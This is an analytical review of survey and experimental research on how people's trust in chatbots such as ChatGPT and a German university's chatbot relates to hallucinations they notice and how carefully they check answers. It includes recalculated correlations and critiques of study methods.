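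All ratings run from 1 to 5. The trust score averages four statements, and the scores for experienced hallucinations and caution average three each. The caution statements cover whether people consider how much factual accuracy matters when deciding whether to use the chatbot, check important information in external sources, and adjust their prompts to get more reliable answers.

### How the same people rated each chatbot

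The table shows the average ratings from the 116 people. The last column shows the average difference between the two chatbots divided by the standard deviation of those differences, with a 95% confidence interval.

| | University chatbot | ChatGPT | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.73 (0.52 to 0.93) |
| Experienced hallucinations | 3.23 | 3.85 | −0.72 (−0.92 to −0.52) |
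| Caution | 4.18 | 4.13 | 0.12 (−0.06 to 0.30) |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | −1.15 (−1.39 to −0.92) |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 | 0.04 (−0.14 to 0.22) |

People trusted the university's chatbot about half a point more, reported fewer hallucinations from it and worried much less about their privacy. All three differences remained significant after the researchers adjusted for testing six hypotheses. The difference in caution was not significant (p = .19).

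Among the 68 people who had never switched the university's chatbot to a different model, the averages were 3.60 against 3.09 for trust and 3.10 against 3.86 for hallucinations, almost the same as for all respondents. Switching models therefore doesn't explain the results.

These respondents trusted ChatGPT less and had noticed more errors from it, so they had two reasons to be more careful with it, yet they reported being about equally careful with both. The data are compatible with a true difference of at most about 0.15 points on the five-point scale, which rules out a large difference despite the small sample.

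One explanation is that caution is a habit people bring to any chatbot. The paper doesn't report the correlation between people's ratings of the two chatbots, but it can be estimated from the test statistics, because the differences between two ratings vary less when the ratings rise and fall together. The estimated correlation is about 0.75 for caution and 0.55 for trust. So people who were cautious with one chatbot were usually cautious with the other, while their trust depended more on the chatbot.

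Alternatively, people may have repeated their earlier answers. The survey software could not vary the order, so everyone rated the university's chatbot first and then ChatGPT on the same statements. Someone who had just agreed that they check important information in external sources might well agree again without much thought. The fixed order could also have affected trust, since people who had just praised the first chatbot may have rated ChatGPT by comparison.

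### Why the trust gap disappears in another comparison

Among people who used only one of the chatbots, the trust gap was not statistically significant. Those who used only the university's chatbot rated their trust in it at 3.33 on average, and those who used only ChatGPT rated theirs at 3.27 (p = .59). The 95% confidence interval for this gap is about −0.15 to 0.27. The gap was larger among people who used both, with an interval of about 0.39 to 0.66 that does not overlap the first.

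People who used both chatbots trusted ChatGPT less than those who used only ChatGPT (3.08 against 3.27), and trusted the university's chatbot more than those who used only that one (3.60 against 3.33). They also had more privacy concerns about ChatGPT than people who used only ChatGPT (3.61 against 3.17). Some of them had probably started using the university's chatbot because they were uneasy about ChatGPT. If so, they doubted ChatGPT before they tried the university's chatbot, and the university's logo wasn't the only cause of the gap in trust between the two.

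Similar patterns appear among consumers. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. People who used both Claude and a rival ranked Claude as more trustworthy in every pairing, and Claude also had by far the largest gap between users' and non-users' ratings. Zou concludes that people come to trust an assistant by using it, but the gap could also arise because people who already trust Claude choose it.

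The difference in reported hallucinations was more robust. People who used only the university's chatbot reported fewer than people who used only ChatGPT (3.40 against 3.75, p = .01). They were also slightly more cautious (4.29 against 4.10, p = .05), although Hannig and colleagues had predicted that the university's chatbot would make people less cautious.

### How trust, errors and caution were related

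An appendix to the paper gives the correlations among the 116 people, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and experienced hallucinations | −0.36 (−0.51 to −0.19) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.05) |
| Trust and caution | −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.13) | −0.05 (−0.23 to 0.13) |
| Experienced hallucinations and caution | 0.18 (−0.01 to 0.35) | 0.32 (0.15 to 0.48) |

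People who had noticed more hallucinations trusted the chatbot less. The link is moderate at best. In a linear fit, noticed hallucinations account for 13% of the variation in trust in the university's chatbot and 5% for ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two results are also not independent, because they come from the same people in the same sitting.

Trust and caution were almost unrelated for both chatbots. Caution was more closely related to noticed errors, though this was clear only for ChatGPT and less certain for the university's chatbot.

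These figures fit badly with the idea that errors make people cautious by lowering their trust. If errors affected caution only through trust, the correlation between errors and caution should be about the product of the correlation between errors and trust and the correlation between trust and caution. For ChatGPT that is −0.23 × −0.05, or about 0.01. The actual correlation is 0.32, both before and after controlling for trust.

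Errors could still make people more careful without lowering their trust, or careful people may find more errors. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the caution scale could have missed

The caution scale is the survey's weak point. Its alpha was 0.40 for both chatbots, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.18 between the three statements. Dropping any one statement did not raise alpha above 0.41. Hannig and colleagues suggest that the scale mixes precautions people take before getting an answer, such as adjusting the prompt, with those they take afterwards, such as checking the answer.

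Scores were also close to the top of the scale. An average above 4 out of 5 means that a typical respondent agreed with the statements, and someone one standard deviation above the average for the university's chatbot would score 4.86. The scale therefore can't distinguish well between fairly careful and extremely careful people, which is likely to make any correlation with trust look weaker than it is.

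A standard correction estimates what a correlation would be if both scales were free of random noise:

corrected r = r / √(α₁ × α₂)

Here α₁ and α₂ are the alphas of the two scales. For trust and caution with the university's chatbot, the formula gives −0.06 / √(0.59 × 0.40), or about −0.12. Dividing the ends of the confidence interval by the same square root widens it to between −0.49 and 0.27. The paper doesn't make this correction, but its published figures are enough to calculate the results below.

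| Corrected correlation | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and experienced hallucinations | −0.52 (−0.73 to −0.27) | −0.31 (−0.52 to −0.07) |
| Trust and caution | −0.12 (−0.49 to 0.27) | −0.09 (−0.43 to 0.24) |
| Experienced hallucinations and caution | 0.31 (−0.02 to 0.61) | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.85) |

The correction increases the uncertainty along with the estimate, so it can't make a weak result stronger. A real link between trust and caution remains possible. With these scales, a true correlation of −0.40 would appear as about −0.19, which a sample of 116 would have only a 55% chance of detecting.

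The corrected intervals may be too wide or too narrow. They treat the alphas as exactly known, but the alphas are estimates from 116 people, so the true uncertainty is greater. But alpha can also understate the reliability of a short scale whose statements deliberately cover different things, which would make the intervals too wide. The estimated correlation of 0.75 between caution with one chatbot and caution with the other suggests that the scale measures something fairly stable about a person. If 0.75 replaces the alpha of 0.40, the corrected correlation for the university's chatbot is −0.09, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.20. However, 0.75 overstates the scale's reliability if people were just repeating their earlier answers.

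The scale mixes behaviours, some of which may rise with trust while others fall, and no correction can fix that. Correlating trust with the statement about external sources alone would help, but the paper does not do this.

Hannig and colleagues have published their dataset, so other researchers could do this. Those researchers could also include everyone who rated each chatbot, not only those who used both. For ChatGPT that is 333 people, and if the correlation between trust and caution stayed at −0.05, its interval would shrink to between −0.16 and 0.06. It would also be useful to test whether the people whose trust differed most between the two chatbots also differed most in how carefully they used them. That would remove the effect of lasting differences between people, such as how careful they generally are.

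### How a general opinion could affect every answer

The link between trust and noticed errors has a different weakness. Each person reported both in the same questionnaire, within a few minutes. Someone who dislikes OpenAI may give ChatGPT low marks for trust and agree that it makes up facts without remembering many actual errors, while someone who likes the company may do the opposite. Trust and reported errors would then be correlated even if noticing an error had no effect on trust. Researchers use the term shared-method bias for distortions caused by measuring everything in the same way.

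The privacy answers give some reason to suspect this. Whether a company keeps people's chats has little to do with whether its chatbot invents references. Yet people with more privacy concerns reported more hallucinations, with a correlation of 0.31 for the university's chatbot and 0.29 for ChatGPT. They also trusted the chatbots less (−0.48 and −0.35).

A partial correlation estimates how closely trust and noticed errors are related among people with the same level of privacy concern. With T for trust, H for experienced hallucinations and P for privacy concerns, the formula is

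r(TH, holding P fixed) = [r(TH) − r(TP) × r(HP)] / √[(1 − r(TP)²) × (1 − r(HP)²)]

For the university's chatbot, the numerator is −0.36 − (−0.48 × 0.31) = −0.21 and the denominator is 0.83, so the correlation shrinks from −0.36 to about −0.25 (95% interval −0.42 to −0.07). For ChatGPT, it shrinks from −0.23 to about −0.14 (95% interval −0.32 to 0.04), so the true correlation could be zero. The paper does not report these partial correlations or the corrected ones, which are all calculated from its published figures.

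This calculation may remove too much. Suppose an invented reference makes someone trust ChatGPT less and then wonder what else OpenAI gets wrong, including how it handles their data. The error would have caused their privacy concerns, so holding those concerns fixed would hide part of the error's effect on trust. Privacy may also be part of what people mean by trusting a chatbot.

Ratings of usefulness and ease of use, by contrast, suggest that liking or disliking ChatGPT did not drive all the answers. If it had, people who reported many hallucinations should have called ChatGPT less useful and harder to use. People who found it more useful trusted it considerably more (r = 0.56) but reported about as many hallucinations as everyone else (r = 0.02). People who found it easier to use reported more (r = 0.26), perhaps because experienced users find it easy and have also seen more of its mistakes.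 Holding usefulness fixed changes the correlation between trust and reported hallucinations only slightly, to about −0.31 for the university's chatbot and −0.29 for ChatGPT.

A general opinion therefore can't easily explain the whole link, but a narrower suspicion of AI companies could, since it might affect answers about privacy and errors without making the chatbot seem less useful.

A tendency to agree with any statement in a questionnaire would have the opposite effect. It would weaken the negative correlation between trust and hallucinations, because people with this tendency would score high on both. They would also score high on caution, which might explain some of the positive correlation between hallucinations and caution. But there is little sign of this tendency. People who agreed more with the statements about caution did not agree more with those about trust, privacy risks or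 energy use (all correlations are between −0.06 and 0.04).

The paper includes collinearity statistics, which researchers sometimes use to look for shared-method bias. These statistics cover two regression models, one on trust in the university and one on how often people used each chatbot, but not the correlations between trust, errors and caution.

### Whether people misjudged the university's chatbot

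Hannig and colleagues suggest that people were miscalibrated, because they reported fewer hallucinations from the university's chatbot, which may have produced more than ChatGPT. The researchers gave both chatbots the same 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite wrong answers based on popular misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 of them and ChatGPT to 19.

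Chance could easily produce this gap. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, equally accurate chatbots would differ by at least this much about one time in five (p ≈ 0.2). Both chatbots answered the same questions, so a better test would count the questions that only one of them got wrong, but the paper doesn't give results for each question. If both got the same 15 questions wrong, for example, the university's chatbot would have made ten other errors and ChatGPT four, and p would be 0.18. The difference would pass the usual 5% threshold only if the university's chatbot also got wrong every question that ChatGPT did.

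Even if the gap were reliable, it would only apply to an unusual set of questions. The people who rated the chatbots mostly used them to review or improve texts (70.7% in both groups), and a chatbot that repeats more misconceptions about science won't necessarily be worse at correcting a paragraph.

The researchers also ran a second test, HaluEval, which uses 10,000 examples to measure whether a model can recognise hallucinations. This is a different skill from avoiding them. The university's chatbot scored slightly higher, at 71.9% against 70.1%. Together, the two tests give little reason to think either chatbot was clearly more accurate in everyday use.

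The survey asked people what errors they had noticed, and they would probably have noticed more from ChatGPT even if the two chatbots were about equally accurate. They used ChatGPT more often, with 47% using it at least several times a week, compared with 35% for the university's chatbot. More of them also used it to search for information (67% against 53%), a task in which false facts are more likely to come up. Their answers therefore don't necessarily mean that they wrongly believed the university's version made fewer errors.

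Respondents had also had more time to encounter errors in ChatGPT. The university's chatbot was only a few months old, whereas some respondents had probably used ChatGPT since it ran on GPT-3.5 and may have been thinking of errors from that time. They also used ChatGPT privately much more than the university's chatbot, and may have remembered errors from private use even though the survey asked them to think only of study and work.

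Hannig and colleagues accounted for frequency of use, and the difference in noticed errors remained (p = .002). However, they measured only how often people used each chatbot at the time, in categories from "never" to "several times a day", and not how many questions people had asked over the years or what those questions were about.

Higher trust in the university's chatbot isn't necessarily overtrust, either. Only one of the four trust statements is about performance. The university kept chats out of model training and processed data within the EU, so people had good reasons to trust its chatbot more in other respects. They rated the two chatbots as almost equally useful, which suggests they did not think the university's performed much better. Whether a higher trust score indicates overtrust therefore depends on what the score includes. Schlicker and colleagues avoid the term "trust calibration"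 partly because researchers define and measure it in such different ways.

Hannig and colleagues think fewer errors were reported because the logo makes the chatbot seem approved by the university and because people are less alert without a constant warning. They had set out this reasoning before they had any results, predicting in their published plan that people would be less cautious with the university's chatbot and less likely to notice its hallucinations.

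Only the second prediction came true. Hannig and colleagues suggest that the logo and the missing warning may have weakened the quick, intuitive sense that an answer is wrong, without affecting deliberate precautions such as looking things up. This is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the survey didn't measure alertness.

Other results in the paper count somewhat against this explanation. If people transferred their trust in the university to its chatbot, the trust gap should have been larger among those who trusted the university more. Each extra point of trust in the university went with a gap only 0.07 points larger, which could easily be due to chance (p = .44). The 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.23, so a moderate effect remains possible.

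The trust gap did not depend on misunderstanding the chatbot either. The survey ended with a five-question test, which included the false statement that the university offers models it has trained itself. About 22% got everything right and 15% got nothing right. People who knew more still trusted the university's chatbot more than ChatGPT, and the gap was slightly larger for them, though not significantly (p = .22). They may have valued the privacy protections, or been more enthusiastic about the project to begin with.

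The survey cannot isolate the effect of the logo or the warning, because the two chatbots differed in many other ways and everyone rated the university's chatbot before the other one. To measure the logo's effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same chatbot and randomly choose who sees the logo. They would have to vary the warning separately, as some experiments on warnings have done.

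A university's name does not always make a chatbot seem more accurate. *Privacy Perceptions in the Use of ChatGPT Across Different Contexts* (Yang, Wang and Schaub) surveyed 260 students, staff and faculty at the University of Michigan, which also offers its own AI tools. As in Germany, people rated the university's tools higher on privacy, and also on transparency and ethical standards. But they preferred commercial tools for accuracy and efficiency, and rated paid ones such as ChatGPT Plus significantly higher for performance. In the German group, 87% of those who used both chatbots had the free version of ChatGPT, so people in the two surveys may partly have been rating different products.

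## Whether noticing errors lowers trust

In the German university survey, people who had noticed more hallucinations trusted the chatbot less (r = −0.36 for the university's chatbot and −0.23 for ChatGPT). A single survey can't show that noticing an error lowered anyone's trust. Researchers have tested this more directly by asking people how their trust changed and, in experiments, by measuring trust before and after revealing an error.

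### What users say about their own trust

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 187 ChatGPT users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 68% had noticed hallucinations, 18% had not and 14% were unsure. When asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor drop and 31% a significant loss.

These percentages cover all users, including the 32% who had noticed no errors or weren't sure, so they don't show that half of the people who noticed errors lost trust. That share could be anywhere from 28% (19 out of 68), if everyone in the 32% lost trust, to 75% (51 out of 68), if none of them did. The paper doesn't give the breakdown, but the responses are public, so someone could calculate it.

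The survey itself seems to have lowered the trust of at least two people who had never noticed an error, because it showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that now "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts, wondered whether to give it up.

"No change" also covers very different people. Someone who was sceptical from the start had little trust to lose. People whose trust did not change were not necessarily careless users, either. Only 11% of users never checked ChatGPT's output, so at least 38% of all users (49 − 11) reported no change in trust and checked some answers.

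Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), surveyed only people who had received ChatGPT answers they considered deceptive. The researchers use "deceptive" to mean false, inaccurate or misleading, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Of the 220 participants, all in Britain or the United States, 54.1% continued to use ChatGPT afterwards, 38.6% cut back and 7.3% stopped. The share who stopped is probably too low, because the survey required participants to have used ChatGPT in the past six months, which excluded anyone who gave up earlier.

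Many of these answers were not hallucinations. The most common complaint was oversimplification (53.6%), and only 16.4% reported fabricated stories. The survey also asked how worthwhile people found chatting with ChatGPT, which is not the same as trusting it. People who rarely received deceptive answers tended to find it slightly worthwhile. Those who received them very often tended to find it slightly not worthwhile, but there were only 16 people in this group.

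The researchers asked about trust when they interviewed 12 of the participants in January and February 2024. Four said that inaccuracies or limitations had lowered their trust. Three said their trust had risen as they saw what ChatGPT was good for, and most of the others described steady trust or steady scepticism.

Eight of the 12 used ChatGPT less for the task it had got wrong, but only four of these eight had lost trust in it. Two of the other four, a university lecturer and a robotics engineer, had come to trust it more. People can evidently trust a chatbot more overall and still use it less for a task it does badly.

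Reactions to a single hallucination vary just as much. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, sorted people's responses to different kinds of error. After a hallucination, 18% of responses expressed distrust, 20% made trust depend on how the AI performed afterwards, and another 20% accepted that AI can make mistakes. Distrust was about half as common after an ordinary factual error (9%).

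### An experiment that revealed the error

People may misremember how much they used to trust a chatbot. Warren and colleagues avoided this problem in their June 2025 experiment. They had 5,151 Americans rate their trust in a chatbot from 1 to 5 after seeing a screenshot of one answer, and again after learning whether the answer was correct.

At first, people trusted the chatbot almost as much when its answer was wrong as when it was correct. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, which means that a person who saw a correct answer would give a higher trust rating than a person who saw a wrong one about 52% of the time, counting ties as half. After people learned whether the answer was correct, the difference grew to 1.94 standard deviations and the percentage to about 91%.

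Among the roughly 4,100 participants whose screenshot indicated how confident the chatbot was, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points for those who learned that the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 for those who learned that it was right. Because participants were randomly assigned a right or wrong answer, this is strong evidence that learning of an error can lower trust.

The size of the effect in everyday life is much less certain. The participants had never used this chatbot, so they had no earlier good answers to weigh against the bad one. The researchers also reminded them whether the answer had been correct just before the second set of ratings, which probably encouraged lower scores after an error. Nobody had to use the chatbot afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether people would have relied on it less or how long their lower trust would have lasted.

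More importantly, the researchers told people about the error. Ordinary users have to find errors themselves, and the first ratings suggest that most would have missed this one.

Algorithm aversion is the idea that people turn against a machine once they see it fail. Warren and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on it by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose subtitle is that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". This is a stronger claim than that errors lower trust, because "erroneously" means that people abandon an algorithm when they would do better to keep using it.

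The experiment can't test the stronger claim, because nobody knows how much trust this chatbot deserved. Trust fell three times as far after a wrong answer as it rose after a right one, but this need not be an overreaction. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time learns much more from a wrong answer than from a right one.

General lessons about unreliability may have less effect than a specific error. In *Investigating Perceived Reliability of ChatGPT Outputs through Design Change & Educational Interventions*, an honours dissertation at the University of Otago in New Zealand, Ruffell (2025) tried two ways of making students see ChatGPT's output as less reliable. One changed how the text was displayed, and the other taught students about the unreliability of generative AI in seminars and tutorials. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, though many went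 in the expected direction. These exploratory studies could easily have missed a modest effect, so they don't show that such teaching fails.

### Errors over several conversations

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond when the same assistant keeps making mistakes. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 hard questions, each with two options, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student's group, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

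The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

Over the first four conversations, students relied less on an assistant that kept making mistakes. The fifth conversation isn't directly comparable, because it covered a question on which the student had been very unsure (21% confident on average, against 91% for the first four). In that conversation, 61% of students whose assistant had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still adopted its answer. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. People may therefore go back to an assistant they have good reason to doubt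 when they have no firm answer of their own.

Afterwards, students rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation. The average was 4.1 out of 7 for the assistant that had been right four times, 3.9 for the one that had been right half the time, and 2.5 for the one that had always been wrong. The first two are surprisingly close, perhaps partly because the assistant that had been right four times argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation with more than half of its students, who found this out just before they gave their ratings.

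The effect of errors depended on whether students found out about them. In a summary of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received feedback on the correct answers followed a helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people didn't follow the unhelpful model any less than the helpful one. In everyday use, feedback is often late or missing, so people may not discover errors that would lower their trust.

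Their fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers. People followed the AI more often (83% against 65%), which simple algorithm aversion would not predict. However, having a good record rather than a mixed one made more difference for the AI than for the humans, so errors were also more damaging for the AI.

A single error can lower trust. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, 294 people received financial advice over several rounds. Those who received one inaccurate piece of advice in the second round had less trust, were less satisfied and were less inclined to rely on the advice than people whose advice stayed accurate.

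But trust can recover. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* measured people's trust by their behavior over seven rounds of investing with a chatbot. An early success raised the average score from 70.9 to 75.9, and a failure lowered it by about as much, from 76.3 to 71.0. By the last round it had reached 79.3, although the researchers think people may simply have bet everything at the end. A bad investment also differs from a false statement, since even good advice can lose money.

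Trust doesn't always decline as errors add up, either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, trust fell over one series of cases and stayed fairly stable over another. The clinicians also gave incorrect recommendations much lower trust ratings before anyone told them which ones were wrong. Professional knowledge may explain the contrast with Warren's participants, since people who can recognize a bad recommendation don't need outside feedback for their trust to fall.

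### Why frequent users notice more errors and trust more

Polls seem to show that people who see more chatbot errors trust chatbots more, the opposite of what we would expect if errors lowered trust. In YouGov's 2025 poll of Britons, 33% of those who used AI for fact-finding every day said they encountered hallucinations very or fairly often, compared with 23% of everyone who used it for this purpose. Yet 43% of these daily users gave chatbots at least six out of ten for trust, compared with 14% of all AI users.

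Other surveys also link frequent use to trust. The British consumer organisation Which? found in September 2025 that 64% of frequent users of AI search tools trusted them to a reasonable or great extent, compared with 31% of less frequent users. Fußhöller, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions, Usage, and Educational Impact of ChatGPT Among Medical Students in Germany*, surveyed 84 students at Marburg between May and August 2024. Those who used ChatGPT more also trusted its results more (r = 0.37, 95% confidence interval about 0.17 to 0.54).

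In the Marburg survey, 55 of the 75 students who answered a question about their concerns with ChatGPT mentioned incorrect information. The survey did not measure whether students had noticed errors, and they can worry about false answers without having caught one.

YouGov found that, among people who used AI for fact-finding, 21% of those who often encountered hallucinations rated their trust in chatbots at six or more, compared with 35% of those who encountered them infrequently or never. People who noticed more errors therefore did trust chatbots less, which is compatible with daily users, as a group, both noticing more errors and trusting chatbots more.

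It isn't clear exactly whom the 21% and 35% describe. If they covered everyone who used AI for fact-finding, at least 22% of that group would have given a six or higher (0.23 × 21 + 0.50 × 35). Since the group includes at least 80% of AI users, at least 18% of all AI users would have done so, but YouGov reports 14%. The two percentages may therefore come from a smaller group of more regular users.

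Frequent users trust chatbots more despite noticing more errors. This may be because distrustful people stop using chatbots, because good answers outweigh bad ones, or because people keep their trust by limiting it to tasks that chatbots do well.

**Distrustful people stop using chatbots.** Suppose ten people start with trust of 3.5 out of 5 and each notices an error. Five drop to 3.2 and keep using the chatbot, while the other five drop to 2.0 and stop. The errors lowered everyone's trust, but a later survey will show that users have noticed errors and still trust the chatbot far more than non-users do.

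Zhan and colleagues found that some people do stop using chatbots or cut back. One interviewee had "kind of gone back to Google after an initial enthusiasm". The Marburg correlation of 0.37 must also include at least some non-users. Twenty of the 84 students had never used ChatGPT for their medical studies, and the other 64 alone are too few for a correlation of that size to have a p-value below .001. If the non-users stayed away because they distrusted ChatGPT, part of the correlation reflects who chooses to use it.

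The German university survey's correlations may understate how much errors lower trust, because they cover only regular users and exclude people who had given up on ChatGPT after a bad experience.

**Good answers outweigh bad ones.** Suppose a user estimates a chatbot's reliability as the share of its answers that turned out well:

estimated reliability = g / (g + b)

where g is the number of good answers and b the number of bad ones. The table compares two invented users.

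| | Good answers | Bad answers | Estimated reliability | After one more bad answer | After one more good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | 200 | 10 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| New user | 8 | 2 | 80.0% | 72.7% | 81.8% |

The frequent user has noticed five times as many errors as the new user but still has the higher estimate. Another error lowers the frequent user's estimate by less than half a point and the new user's by more than seven. Both users respond reasonably, losing some trust after every error.

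This helps explain why trust fell so far in Warren's experiment. The participants had no experience with that chatbot, so a single error was most of what they knew about it.

The model also shows that trust can fall further than it rises without any algorithm aversion. A bad answer lowers the estimate g/b times as much as a good answer raises it, or four times as much for the new user. The ratio in the experiment was about 3.1 (1.42 / 0.45), roughly what the model predicts for people who expect three answers in four to be right. This comparison is rough because trust ratings aren't probabilities, but it means that the larger drop in trust is not in itself a sign of irrationality.

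People's accounts fit this explanation fairly well, as does the link between usefulness and trust in the German university survey. One of Ryser's respondents put their trust at 90–95% because they usually got very good answers. The three interviewees whose trust had risen since they started using ChatGPT attributed this to its advantages.

The model leaves out how much each error matters. A fake reference that loses a student marks may outweigh fifty well-worded emails. The model also counts every answer that seemed good as good. If 20 of the frequent user's 200 good answers were in fact false, the chatbot's true reliability was 86%, not 95%. Trust may therefore grow with use partly because users miss some errors.

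Noticing errors may lower trust only for the task where they occurred. A student who catches ChatGPT inventing references may stop trusting it for references but still trust it to edit. If they also stop asking for references, they will see fewer errors. If they are later asked how much they trust ChatGPT in general, they may think only of editing and give the same score as before.

About 11% of Ryser's respondents said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted ChatGPT's information "100%" when it was fine to be wrong and "70-80%" when it had to be correct. Half of Zhan's interviewees trusted ChatGPT more in some areas than in others, for example more with language than with politics. One student said that as trust goes down, they "steer clear of using it for tasks where it's not doing great".

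That student's overall trust had also fallen, so narrowing trust doesn't always keep overall trust from falling. But narrowing could explain some of the 49% in Ryser's survey who reported no change. The researchers conclude that most people recalibrated their trust rather than losing it. That is plausible, but they didn't ask for ratings by task before and after an error, so they couldn't measure how common recalibration was.

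### Following users over time

These explanations predict different changes in individuals' trust and participation. If distrustful people stop using chatbots, those with low trust should disappear from later rounds of a survey. If good answers build trust, each person's trust should rise with use, and each new error should matter less. If trust becomes limited to certain tasks, it should hold for those tasks and fall for others. Researchers can test these predictions only by following the same users over time.

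*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used Copilot, a tool that helps write code. More students reported increased trust just after they first used it, and more reported decreased trust after extended use (p = .03 for the trend). Previous Copilot use made no clear difference.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if good answers steadily increased people's trust. Code may be a special case, because it often fails visibly when someone runs it. Programmers get some of the feedback that Jones and colleagues found necessary, while someone who asks a chatbot about history may get none. Students may also have started with easy tasks, which impressed them, and then moved on to harder ones.

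*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) suggests the opposite. Over three waves of questions, participants rated AI as increasingly reliable for solving tasks but became more cautious about the safety of their data. A single score combining the two might have shown no change. The higher reliability ratings may also have been justified, since participants could have been responding to better models rather than forgiving old mistakes.

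Surveys that question a new sample each year are less suited to testing whether noticing errors lowers trust. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026) covers university students and staff from 2024 to 2026 and relies partly on such samples. These surveys can show that average trust at a university has changed, but people who lost trust after an error may have been replaced in the next sample by people who never noticed one.

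The timing of errors needs the same kind of study. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, reports that there is little research on whether early errors damage trust more than late ones, and that the existing results conflict. It also raises the possibility of "AI error blindness", in which people who see errors repeatedly become desensitized to them. A desensitized user and one who has weighed an error against hundreds of good answers would both report steady trust. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether each still notices new errors.

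## Whether distrust or past errors lead to more checking

The two surveys that correlated trust in chatbots with self-reported caution or checking found almost no link, while an experiment that recorded people's browsing found a strong one. People who have noticed more errors tend to be more careful, but it isn't clear whether they noticed the errors or became careful first.

### The argument that trust replaces checking

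The usual argument has three premises:

1. Checking takes time and effort, so people do it only when they have a reason to.
2. Their reason is that they think the answer may be wrong.
3. People who trust a chatbot more expect fewer wrong answers.

If all three hold, people who trust a chatbot more will check it less.

Pyae questions whether checking is much of a burden, since a chatbot user can often look up a fact in seconds. But time matters to some people. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, which sells AI tools, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Forty-four mentioned a lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically. One, who had to meet a daily sales quota or risk losing the job, didn't "have much room to ponder over the result".

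People also check answers they expect to be right. A pharmacist in the same survey double-checked documents about professional training because a mistake could have led to suspension. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents was more likely to verify an answer if it seemed illogical, but also if an error would have a greater impact or if they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge. Neither of the last two reasons is clearly a sign that the answer is wrong.

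A general trust score may be a poor guide to what someone expects from a particular answer, even though it seems true almost by definition that trust lowers the expectation of errors.

### People who trust chatbots and still check

Pyae published the most direct test of the argument in July 2026. Of the 153 respondents, 67.3% used chatbots daily and 69.9% were students. They rated how much they generally trusted the chatbot's answers and how strongly they agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". About two-thirds (67.3%) agreed with the statement.

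The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. In the German university survey, the correlations for a broader caution scale were similar (−0.06 and −0.05). Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, that people keep up whether or not they trust the chatbot. One respondent usually trusted the chatbot when they had given it all the necessary data, but added, "i always check the response".

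The result depends heavily on five people who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. Without them, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. This is still not statistically significant, and Pyae says that the finding survives. But the estimate is compatible with a small negative link, and the interval includes correlations approaching −0.3.

Five people out of 153 can shift the correlation this much because someone who answers 5 to everything scores high on both trust and checking, and someone who answers 1 to everything scores low on both. Either pattern raises the correlation, whatever the person actually does with chatbots. The paper doesn't report which responses the five gave, but four people who answered 5 throughout and one who answered 1 would produce almost exactly this shift. The person answering 1 would have about three times the influence of each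 of the others, because the average ratings (3.20 for trust and 3.83 for checking) are further from 1 than from 5.

Removing these five people still leaves in those with a milder tendency to agree, such as someone who alternates between 4 and 5. Their answers could still hide part of a negative link. But some of the five may have meant what they said.

Pyae also asked about practices that change a chatbot's answer or action rather than test it. People who trusted chatbots more were slightly more likely to ask for a better answer (r = 0.23), to feel comfortable telling the chatbot it was wrong (0.22) and to want to approve automated actions (0.19). These links were weaker (0.12 to 0.14) and not significant when Pyae used the rank order of participants' responses. If the links are real, a plausible reason is that people put more work into a tool they think well of.

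Satisfaction may explain these correlations, because people who are pleased with chatbots may both trust them more and use them more actively, or may agree more readily with statements about them. The last column below, calculated from Pyae's published correlations, estimates how trust and each practice are related among equally satisfied people.

| Practice | Correlation with trust | Same, with satisfaction held fixed |
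|---|---|---|
| Double-checking before acting | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Asking for a better answer | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Feeling comfortable correcting the chatbot | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Approving automated actions | 0.19 | −0.01 |

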